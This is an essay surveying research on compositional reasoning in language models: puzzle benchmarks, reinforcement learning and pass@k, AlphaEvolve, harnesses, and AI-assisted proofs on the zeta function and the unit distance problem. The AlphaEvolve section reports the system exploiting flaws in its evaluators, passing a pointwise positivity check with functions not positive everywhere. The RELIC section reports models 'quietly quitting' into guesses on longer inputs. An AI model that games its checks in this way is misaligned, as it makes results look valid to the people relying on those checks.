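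DeepSeek-R1's results on the Tower of Hanoi fit this arithmetic well. It solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disc puzzles, which corresponds to 99.3 percent accuracy per move. At that rate it should solve 43 percent of puzzles with seven discs and 3 percent with nine. The researchers report that it collapses at nine discs. A constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden breakdown, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves.

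Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results do not fit this pattern. With ten discs it made more than 100 correct moves, but with 12 it went wrong before move 50. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins with the complete solution for ten, so the model failed earlier on the same sequence of moves. It seems to have carried out the procedure less reliably when the task was larger.

River Crossing is the hardest result to explain by the length of the chain. With three pairs, the puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves, so the objections about output limits and impossible puzzles don't apply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made an invalid move after about four moves, though it almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that solutions to River Crossing with more than two pairs are rare online, and that the model therefore had little to recall. Lawsen's explanation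 for such contrasts is that a simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require search. River Crossing alone can't separate these explanations, because it is both less familiar than the Tower of Hanoi and harder to plan.

### Recognising strings from an unfamiliar grammar

A test with newly generated problems avoids the question of whether the model has seen them before. In *RELIC*, published in July 2026, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave models an invented grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. A grammar is a list of replacement rules. For example, one rule may replace S with A followed by B, and others may replace A and B with further pairs or with final symbols. To show that a string is valid, the model has to find a series of replacements that produces exactly that string. The parts of the string constrain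 one another, because wherever the model splits it, both pieces have to match the same rule.

The benchmark has 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules for each type of replacement, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would score 50 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4 percent, o4-mini 59.2 percent and GPT-4.1 53.9 percent. All of them did much better on small grammars and short strings, and on the largest grammars every model scored about as well as guessing.

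The number of steps that standard methods need for this task grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string five times as long takes 125 times as many steps. The models' output grew far more slowly, peaked at about a tenth of the token limit, and then shrank as the strings got longer. The GPT-4.1 models' visible reasoning changed at about the same point. On short strings they tried to derive the string from the rules, and on longer ones they increasingly guessed from superficial features such as length. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". They infer that o3 and o4-mini did the same, although OpenAI hides those models' full reasoning.

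Both *RELIC* and the Apple study found that models gave up with most of their token allowance unused. Transformer theory implies that these tasks require a longer chain of thought, so the immediate problem was how the models used their allowance. Developers can try to correct that behaviour through training, which could not remove a mathematical limit. The models might still have failed if they had continued, because they also made mistakes while following a valid method.

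### New combinations and familiar positions

Pruthi and colleagues, whose transformers became less accurate when functions appeared in unfamiliar positions, also worked out how to measure the unfamiliarity. What they call module coverage is how well the training data covers the positions and neighbours that each function has in the test. For positions, they use

D = (1/k) × Σⱼ KL(test distribution at position j ‖ training distribution at position j)

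where k is the length of the sequence and KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. D is zero if every function is as common at each position in the test as it was in training. Accuracy fell steadily as D rose. Even models that wrote out every intermediate result did well on sequences of a new length only if it was close to the length they had practised.

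For models trained only on final answers, the scores depended heavily on how strictly the researchers defined a new combination. On sequences of six functions, accuracy was 4 percent when they excluded every test sequence that gave the same output as a training sequence on at least 1 percent of inputs. Accuracy was 84 percent when they excluded only those that agreed on at least 95 percent of inputs. They found a similar effect when the pretrained model Llama 3-8B had to predict the output of computer programs. Fine-tuning helped considerably if the training set contained other programs that computed the same functions as the test programs, and very little otherwise.

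### From small models to large ones

The most tightly controlled of these experiments used the smallest models. Pruthi and colleagues' main networks have three layers. Nobody outside the leading companies could run the same experiment on a commercial model, because it requires knowing and controlling the model's training data. Apple's study and *RELIC* tested leading models, but only those from early 2025.

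Bubeck's complaint about obsolete models is probably justified, because specific limits such as four-digit multiplication or eight discs are unlikely to apply to the best models of late 2026. On the chains of different skills described earlier, large models lost much less of their score than a small one, so better models are clearly better at chaining steps. But errors compound over a chain in models of any size, so greater accuracy allows longer chains, not unlimited ones. Binghui Peng told Quanta Magazine that larger models can solve much harder problems, but that one can always make the problems larger too.

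Models may also still be weak at lengths they haven't practised. This weakness appeared in Lake and Baroni's small transformer, in Pruthi and colleagues' networks and in a model with seven billion weights, each time after training that had improved composition at other lengths. The leading companies may have overcome it, or they may have trained their models on chains so long that outsiders rarely try longer ones, and everyday use would not show which.

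I think the small-model results are good evidence that knowing the parts doesn't automatically enable a system to combine them, but poor evidence that large models can't learn to do so. Repeating the Apple experiments on current models would not settle whether they can, because the puzzles and the debate about them have been online since June 2025 and the models may have trained on them. *RELIC* is a better test because its software can generate grammars that no model has seen, along with invalid strings that differ only slightly from valid ones.

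## Whether training and search create new combinations

A model that has learned every part of a task can still fail at the whole task. Developers have two main remedies. They can train the model on whole tasks until it succeeds more often, or they can leave its weights unchanged and add software that makes many attempts, checks them and joins the useful pieces. If a new combination appears, it may come from what the model has learned, from the number of attempts or from the software. Much of the dispute is about which of these contributes most.

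### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

When the answers can be checked automatically, reinforcement learning runs in a loop:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several complete attempts, for example eight. Each word involves some chance, so the attempts differ.
2. A verifier gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right (or the program passes its tests) and 0 if not. It ignores the reasoning.
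3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. In a widely used version called GRPO, attempt i gets the score (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where rᵢ is its reward.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the text of attempts with positive scores becomes slightly more likely and the text of the others slightly less likely.

If two of the eight attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight, so training can rarely strengthen a combination the model almost never produces.

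A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate only the correct attempts but does not make the wrong ones less likely.

### What pass@k measures

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The 63 percent in the earlier example, with a 1 percent chance per attempt and 100 attempts, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰.

In an experiment nobody knows p. Researchers therefore collect n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

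pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. For example, if 2 of 200 attempts are correct and k is 100, the fraction is (100 × 99) / (200 × 199), or about 0.25, and the estimate is 75 percent. That is above 63 percent even though 2 in 200 is 1 percent, because a single batch is a noisy sample. Another batch might contain one correct attempt, which gives 50 percent, or none, which gives zero. Over many batches the estimates average out to the right value. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

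### Evidence that training only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. It used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model could solve a problem within a few hundred attempts before this training, the training did not create the ability. The study compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but when both had tens or hundreds of attempts, the original versions caught up and usually overtook them.

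One run trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. The table gives the share of those problems that it solved:

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The two columns can move in opposite directions because training makes a model favor approaches that already work. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5 percent of the time, and training raises one rate to 90 percent but lowers the other to 0.1 percent. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5 to 45 percent, while the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100 to 61 percent.

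On 30 problems from a 2024 American school competition, the trained model solved 19, and the original model solved those and four more. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to the hardest problems, and could judge six problems for each model. They found at least one valid derivation for five of the six from the original model and four of the six from the trained one.

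Yue and colleagues did find a kind of training that adds abilities. A model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its original version no matter how many attempts each was allowed. The researchers think reinforcement learning stays close to the text the original model tends to produce because the space of possible texts is so vast. Programs learning Go could start from random moves and still win some games, but a language model that strays far from its usual text mostly writes nonsense and earns no reward.

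However, "already there" is a matter of degree, since a model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The degree matters most for long chains of steps. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each right 30 percent of the time, it completes the chain about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the rate to 80 percent per step, the model completes the chain about once in nine attempts. Training that only makes each step more reliable can therefore let a model produce whole solutions that the original model would practically never have produced.

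### Evidence that training teaches composition

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR conference in 2026) used a task that the model could not have seen before. The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, first learned what each function does. It then had to predict the output of combinations such as func_2(func_16(x)), given the functions' names but not their definitions. The researchers trained it on combinations of some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

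| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | below 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning, pairs | 64% | 27–30% | 15% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also helped with chains of three and four, though each extra function cut accuracy by about half. Models given the other kinds of training usually ignored one of the functions or misread how they were nested. The model trained with reinforcement learning never ignored a function, and most of its errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

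Yuan and colleagues then repeated the pass@k comparison. On problems with one or two functions, the gap between the trained and untrained models shrank with more attempts, as Yue's group had found. With five functions, the gap grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan's group concludes that the earlier result came at least partly from testing models on problems they could already solve.

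The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown scored about 17 percent on problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on combined string functions, with no further Countdown practice, it scored 35 percent. A model with only the string training failed completely, so the ability to compose helped only when the model already knew the basics of Countdown.

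This is good evidence that training can teach a model to compose, but only in a limited sense. The string task specifies which functions to use and in what order, so the model doesn't have to find the combination, only execute it. The first stage may also have made the starting point artificially bad, because practising functions one at a time could have taught the model to look for only one. Countdown requires the player to choose the combination, and accuracy with four numbers was still only about 6 percent.

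### What reconciles the two findings

According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning produces gains that remain when the model gets 128 attempts at each problem only if pretraining left room for improvement and the problems are at the edge of what the model can do. Yuan's longer chains met both conditions, but standard mathematics and coding tests often fail the first because models have read so much similar material.

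The second condition follows from the way rewards work. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment on chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone never reached 3 percent accuracy because the model rarely produced a correct attempt to learn from. When the researchers first trained the model on examples of composition, it started at about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 50 percent with half as much training text.

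The practice problems also have to require composition. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not teach a model to combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) applies this to ordinary mathematics by joining two problems so that the model needs the answer to one to solve the other. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69 percent after training on joined problems and 40 percent after training on separate ones. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78 and 58 percent.

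It is easiest to see how training creates new combinations in small models whose entire training history is known. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) first taught a transformer to simplify strings of symbols one replacement at a time. Reinforcement learning made the single replacements more reliable. The model then began to merge several replacements into one valid step, which it reused in other problems. Rejection fine-tuning instead produced many invalid shortcuts. The paper reports a similar effect of reinforcement learning in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model, on the simplification of logic circuits. After training, the model found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before.

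Unlike Abdulsalam and colleagues, who found construction, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found selection between known methods. In *Select and Improve*, they trained versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either at random. They then applied reinforcement learning with longer puzzles. Models that knew one method levelled off at 50 to 60 percent. The model that knew both reached at least 95 percent, mainly because it learned which method suited which puzzle, and no new method appeared. Choosing well between known methods is part of what Gowers means by judgement, and the model learned to do this only from whether its answers were right or wrong, although it had just two methods to choose from.

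Some structures remain hard even after training on composition. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and represented each solution as a tree of operations. The models learned to use tree shapes absent from training, but stayed weak on shapes with most of the calculation on the right, such as 3 × (8 − (10 ÷ 5)). One plausible reason is that a model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to the 3 before working out what to multiply it by.

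New methods are harder still. *OMEGA* (2025) uses three categories close to Boden's and reports accuracy near zero in most settings on problems that need a qualitatively different strategy. It also found that training on separate mathematical skills helped little on problems that combine them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found better transfer for programs that simulate bouncing objects, which it says is because code modules can be merged without new steps of reasoning. But its models also stayed near zero when the motion required a new kind of solution. Both results come from much smaller training runs than those behind the best models of late 2026.

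### AlphaEvolve and search outside the model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves computer programs through repeated attempts, without changing the weights of the language model it uses. It keeps a population of programs and gives some of the better ones to the model, which writes modified versions. An evaluator runs each version and scores the result, and the best go into the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it for several.

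Each program usually searches for a mathematical object instead of describing one directly. It has a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and starts from the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates. The final result often comes from a sequence of programs, in which early ones make large improvements and later ones refine them. Because each program builds on the object the previous one left, the sequence is a composition, but no single call to the model had to plan it.

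This kind of search works best when the score rises gradually as a candidate gets closer to a solution. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, scoring the distances between them worked better than counting how many touched, because the distances also showed how close the cylinders were to touching. The system also exploited flaws in its evaluators. For example, when an evaluator checked that a function was positive only at selected points, the system could find functions that passed the check but weren't positive everywhere.

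The quality of the language model mattered more on some problems than on others. On one problem about functions, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but could still beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder geometry problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that included a cheaper model sometimes did better than runs that used only the best models, perhaps because the cheaper model's ideas, though weaker, were more varied.

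Human advice could matter more than either. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. In a plane of q² points, AlphaEvolve's first sets left out only about q log q points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how, it quickly found sets that left out about that many.

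Georgiev and colleagues judge that AlphaEvolve is good at finding "the right combination of standard ideas" when nobody has had the time to look for it, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. This fits the view that models build new combinations by searching. However, it describes one system from 2025, which uses a model to vary programs rather than to reason at length about a proof.

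### What a harness adds

A harness can also divide a task instead of repeating it. In the least-to-most experiment on SCAN, people designed the decomposition, but models can partly do this themselves. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to split mathematical problems into sub-questions and rewarded it when a solver given those sub-questions got the right answer at least once. The sub-questions raised pass@k, which suggests that the solver already had the knowledge but often failed to combine it.

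Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, study this idea for tasks with very long inputs. Their main example is the Recursive Language Model, or RLM. The harness stores the input outside the model, runs code, passes short pieces of text to fresh calls of the model and collects the answers. The model divides the task, writes the code and handles each piece. Given a huge list of questions and asked to count those about places, it can write a loop that sends a few questions at a time to further calls to be labelled, then counts the ones labelled as being about places. The whole task may be far longer than anything in training, but each call receives a short problem similar to those in training. Zhang and colleagues call this property "locally in-distribution".

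One study trained models on short tasks and tested them on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. With the RLM harness, performance on long tasks rose roughly in step with performance on short ones. Without a harness, the model improved on short tasks but much less on long ones. Some of what the RLM learned also carried over to other subjects. For instance, practice at labelling questions by type helped it identify spam. A model using a harness like those of common coding agents did less well on such tasks, partly because it learned habits that fail when there is more data, such as reading a fixed portion of it.

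They also tested two models on eight harder benchmarks. The scores are averages:

| Setting | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM harness, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM harness, trained on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM harness, reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM harness, imitation of worked synthetic tasks | – | 58.5 |

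The harness helped the stronger model and hurt the weaker one, which was worse at using it. About half of the stronger model's gain came from a single benchmark with roughly 456 million tokens of text. Without the harness, the stronger model scored zero on that benchmark because it could not read that much text, so this half of the gain reflects access to the text more than composition.

The training of the best version, RLM-27B, also depended a good deal on a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. For each benchmark, Claude studied separate examples, proposed a way to divide the work, and built artificial tasks that called for the same division. The smaller model then learned from solutions that followed the proposed division. The experiment shows that a model can learn to apply a decomposition through a harness, but it is weaker evidence that a model can invent one.

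In another test, RLM-27B had to solve four tasks in a row, with each right answer unlocking the next task. It solved individual tasks 97.5 percent of the time, so if errors were independent, it would finish about 90 percent of the sequences. It finished only 55.2 percent when it worked through all four in one growing record. Suggesting in the prompt that it hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered this to 47.2 percent, but training it to do so raised it to 77.5 percent. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the accumulated text rather than the tasks themselves.

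The benchmarks suit this method because their parts can mostly be handled separately and joined afterwards. In an interlocking structure, one call may have to change its answer because of what another call found. A harness can pass findings between calls, but these experiments hardly test whether that works.

### Sixty copies of Claude and the zeta function

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that worked on a problem much harder to divide. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that matter for the distribution of primes lie on one vertical line. In August 2026 the proven minimum was 41.6 percent of them. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. It did not succeed, but it raised the minimum to 67.2 percent.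 (Levent Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis with Claude in November, which Understanding AI reported, has since overtaken this bound.)

Claude first tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model with their own tasks. By Anthropic's count, two developed the central ideas, 13 contributed ideas to them, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments and two helped write the paper. The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

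Claude combined pieces that were already in the literature. Work by Aryan, and then by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, had made it possible to use techniques from 1973 without assuming the hypothesis. Claude combined this work with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. The proof studies a quadratic form, an expression that assigns a number to each function in a certain space. Zeros on the line are associated with directions in which the form is positive, and zeros off the line with directions in which the form is negative. Claude treated all these directions together and used an inequality to turn information about averages into a count.

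A simple inequality of this type shows how such a count is possible. If a list of numbers has a positive sum, the number of positive entries is at least

(sum of the numbers)² / (sum of their squares)

For 3, 2, 1 and −1 this gives 25 / 15, or about 1.7, so at least two entries must be positive. The two sums are enough to show this without seeing the list. Similarly, a proof can give a minimum number of zeros on the line without locating each one.

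This is close to the kind of discovery that Patel found missing, a connection between published results that specialists had not made. It is also composition, because the older results had to supply exactly the estimates that the inequality needs. It is limited evidence of judgement, since the ideas that worked came after hundreds that did not, and half of the subagents produced nothing useful. Sumner supplied no mathematics, but he decided that Claude should continue when it doubted it could make progress. Scientific American adds that Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to the related question, which in hindsight was a good choice.

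Unlike AlphaEvolve, Claude had no score to show that it was getting closer to a proof, so its subagents had to judge unfinished arguments themselves. They then looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and searched 54 papers to check that it was new. Claude and another employee later produced a version that passed a check in Lean, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work. The subagents found the proof before the Lean check, so the check did not help them find it.

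### Whether it matters what does the composing

Someone who needs a theorem has little reason to care whether one pass through a network, a long chain of thought or 60 subagents put it together. People also rely on paper, software and colleagues, and we still say a mathematician composed a proof even if a referee found a mistake in the draft.

The source of the new combinations matters more for predicting where a system will fail. If they come from search with an evaluator, the system needs a quick and reliable check, and will do worse in fields where judging a result takes years. If they depend on a harness that divides the work, the system will struggle with tasks that can't be divided cleanly. If the ability is in the model itself, the model can use it in another harness or on a task without a verifier, though Yuan's Countdown experiment suggests that it still needs the right pieces.

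Researchers can test for this by changing one component at a time, but the components' effects don't simply add up. The RLM harness raised one model's average by 15.6 points and lowered another's by 7.3, so its effect depends on the model. Training also changes how much the results depend on search. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B needed up to 256 attempts and a verifier to solve two thirds of the problems in Yue's experiment. Afterwards, it solved 42.5 percent of them in a single attempt, so training had replaced much of the search.

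## One proof taken apart: the unit distance problem

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 is a good case for studying what a model can put together by itself, because the model worked with almost no harness. According to OpenAI (2026), the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that had no special training in mathematics and no software for searching through proof strategies. The model received the problem statement and wrote an answer about three pages long. Mathematicians have since worked out which parts of that answer are old and what each part must do for the others to work.

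### Counting pairs at distance one

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row make 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid makes 12, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains. A finer grid can make more pairs because points can also be one unit apart diagonally. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives two examples. With a spacing of 1/5, a point has 12 others at distance one: those 5 steps away along an axis, and those 3 steps away along one axis and 4 along the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². With a spacing of 1/√65, it has 16, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7².

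More neighbours don't always mean more pairs. In a 16 × 16 grid, a spacing of 1/5 gives 976 pairs and a spacing of 1/√65 only 912, because more of the 16 neighbours fall outside the grid. Erdős worked out how fine the grid should be for a given number of points and found that it can have at least

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The best upper bound, which Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3). For a million points, n^(4/3) is 100 million, so there was a lot of room between the bounds.

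OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance, but it did not calculate δ. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) sharpened every step of the proof and reached an exponent of 1.014. This lower bound exceeds the grid's only for enormous sets. By a rough calculation that ignores lower-order terms, the number of points would have about 10²¹ digits.

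### Why the grid runs out of small primes

A grid point (a, b) can also be written as the complex number a + bi, which is called a Gaussian integer when a and b are whole numbers. Some ordinary primes split into two Gaussian integer factors. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a number with squared length 65, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Two choices for each prime give four numbers, and turning each by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees gives all 16 neighbours.

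Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours:

| Primes | Squared length | Neighbours at distance one | Grid steps per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 5, 13 | 65 | 16 | 8.1 |
| 5, 13, 17 | 1,105 | 32 | 33 |
| 5, 13, 17, 29 | 32,045 | 64 | 179 |

But each doubling uses a larger prime than the last, so it requires a larger increase in the number of grid points needed to cover the same area. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. To beat the grid by a fixed power of n, a construction needs an unlimited supply of small primes.

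### How the construction fits together

The model found such a supply by changing the number system. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* contains the model's original answer and a longer version that people edited.

A number field is a number system that extends the fractions with solutions of polynomial equations. The numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions, form a field of degree 2, because each number takes two fractions to specify. In a field of degree f, one ordinary prime can split into as many as f factors. The proof starts with a field L of degree f that contains only real numbers, however one embeds it in the complex numbers, and then adds i. If a prime such as 5 or 13 splits as far as possible, it supplies f pairs of factors, compared with one pair in the Gaussian integers. With t such primes, there are tf pairs and 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each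 pair. So the number of choices can grow without larger primes if **the same t primes keep splitting this way as the degree grows**.

These factors are ideals, which stand in here for factors that usually don't exist as numbers in the field. Ideals fall into classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class corresponds to a number. If there are h classes, at least 2^(tf)/h of the choices must be in the same one. (For example, 1,024 choices in 100 classes put at least 11 in one class.) The number of classes could be large enough to cancel the gain, so the proof needs **fields with a bounded root discriminant**. The discriminant measures how sparsely a field's integers are spread out, and the root discriminant is its nth root, where n is the field's degree. If the root discriminant stays bounded, h is at most H^f for some fixed number H. At least (2^t/H)^f choices then remain, which is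 enough if 2^t is larger than H.

The fields come from a class field tower, an infinite sequence in which each field contains the one before. The tower has a group of symmetries, which mathematicians describe by generators (basic symmetries that combine to give all the others) and relations (equations between them). Forcing a prime to split throughout the tower adds relations, and too many relations could make the tower stop. A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich guarantees that it continues forever if

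number of relations ≤ (number of generators)² / 4

These requirements conflict. A larger t gives more choices but adds relations. More generators allow more relations, but they require a more complicated starting field, which raises H. The model controlled these quantities with one number, ℓ, the number of primes used to build the starting field. There are at least ℓ − 1 generators, and the model set t to roughly ℓ²/100, which keeps the relations within the limit when ℓ is large. log H grows only about as fast as ℓ log ℓ, so t eventually overtakes it. Ignoring constant factors, when ℓ is 100, t is 100 and ℓ log ℓ is 460, but when ℓ is 10,000, t is 1,000,000 and ℓ log ℓ is about 92,000. So for large enough ℓ, 2^t exceeds H and the tower is still infinite.

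The proof next turns the remaining choices into **numbers of absolute value one** by dividing a number by its complex conjugate, as in (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5. Adding such a number to a point moves the point by exactly one unit. A region of the plane can contain infinitely many of the field's integers, so we can't use all of them as points. The same problem arises with simpler numbers such as a + b√2, where a and b are ordinary integers, because they come as close to zero as we like. The proof therefore gives each number f complex coordinates, one for each way of placing L among the real numbers. In this higher-dimensional space the field's integers form a regular lattice, and only finitely many have all their coordinates smaller in absolute value than a given limit.

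A move must not carry most points out of this box, as one with length 1 in one coordinate and 1,000 in another usually would. Adding i to a field like L prevents such uneven lengths, because any number in the resulting field with absolute value one in one coordinate has absolute value one in all of them. Some points near the edge still leave the box, but the model made the box large enough that the loss is smaller than the gain.

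The last step is **projection to the plane**, which keeps one coordinate and drops the others. The moves still have length one. No two points land in the same place, because their difference is a nonzero number in the field, and such a number has no zero coordinates.

The fixed list of primes also limits the number of points. The moves are fractions whose denominators depend only on those primes, so the points can't crowd together too much, and there are at most e^(Bf) of them for a fixed B. The numbers of moves and points therefore both grow exponentially with f. Suppose each extra degree doubles the number of moves and multiplies the number of points by at most 1,000. Then a set of n points has at least about n^0.1 moves, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2. Erdős thought a fixed power of n like this was impossible.

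The result is correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes only the Golod–Shafarevich theorem and an older estimate by Shafarevich for the number of relations.

### Old parts and new joints

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives a simpler proof, traces where the original's ingredients came from and includes individual comments from the mathematicians.

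| Ingredient | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|
| Many equal lengths from primes that split | Erdős's grid argument, 1946 |
| Infinite towers with bounded root discriminant | Golod and Shafarevich, 1964 |
| Making chosen primes split throughout a tower | Hajir and Maire, 2001; with Ramakrishna, 2021 |
| Sorting products of small split primes into classes | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, using an idea of Michel and Soundararajan |
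| Useful high-dimensional lattices from towers | Lenstra's codes; Litsyn and Tsfasman's sphere packings |
| Letting the degree grow in the unit distance problem | None known |
| The two lemmas that connect the number theory to the geometry | None known in this form |

One of the two lemmas turns a lattice with many suitable moves into a set of points in the plane, and the other produces the moves from split primes. The second lemma resembles Ellenberg and Venkatesh's argument, but they needed only one number and cared about the size of its denominator, whereas this proof needs a huge supply of numbers and works with any fixed denominator.

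The simplified proof also has looser constraints than the model's. After reading the original, Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough if one uses high powers of its factors. Alon and colleagues take the prime 101 and build their tower from 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. This tower has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, which is below the threshold of 5²/4 = 6.25, so it is infinite. The resulting δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive δ disproves the conjecture. Alon and colleagues call the model's balance between t and H "unnecessarily subtle", since a known theorem allows as many split primes as one wants. The model missed a simplification, but it made the parts fit together under tighter conditions than necessary.

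Bubeck told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", but Arul Shankar, one of the nine, credited it with original, ingenious ideas. Bill Gasarch took a position between them in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), saying that the necessary ideas existed but the right combination was hard to find, and that the line between combining ideas and inventing them is very thin.

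Two of the nine were uneasy about credit. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard pointed out that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas, although a model is in some sense familiar with all of the literature. Victor Wang asked whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had imagined that an AI might use their work to produce headline results.

### How the model found its way

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* gives some idea of the search. The model first tried simpler constructions. One took d unit vectors and used the sum of each subset as a point. Ten vectors give 1,024 points and 5,120 pairs one unit apart, but as d grows, n points give only about ½n log₂ n such pairs, fewer than in Erdős's grid. The model also considered and rejected roots of unity, shifted grids and arrangements borrowed from finite arithmetic.

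It then reasoned that the best arrangements can always have algebraic coordinates, possibly of enormous degree, and that this might lead to counterexamples. "Number fields deserve a closer look," it wrote. It calculated that if the prime 2 split completely in fields of high degree, almost every pair of points could be one unit apart. This contradicted the n^(4/3) upper bound, so it looked for a factor it had left out and identified the discriminant. It then described a tower with bounded root discriminant and a fixed prime that splits completely, which is close to the final solution. But it wrote that it knew of no ready-made theorem, and returned to other ideas for several pages.

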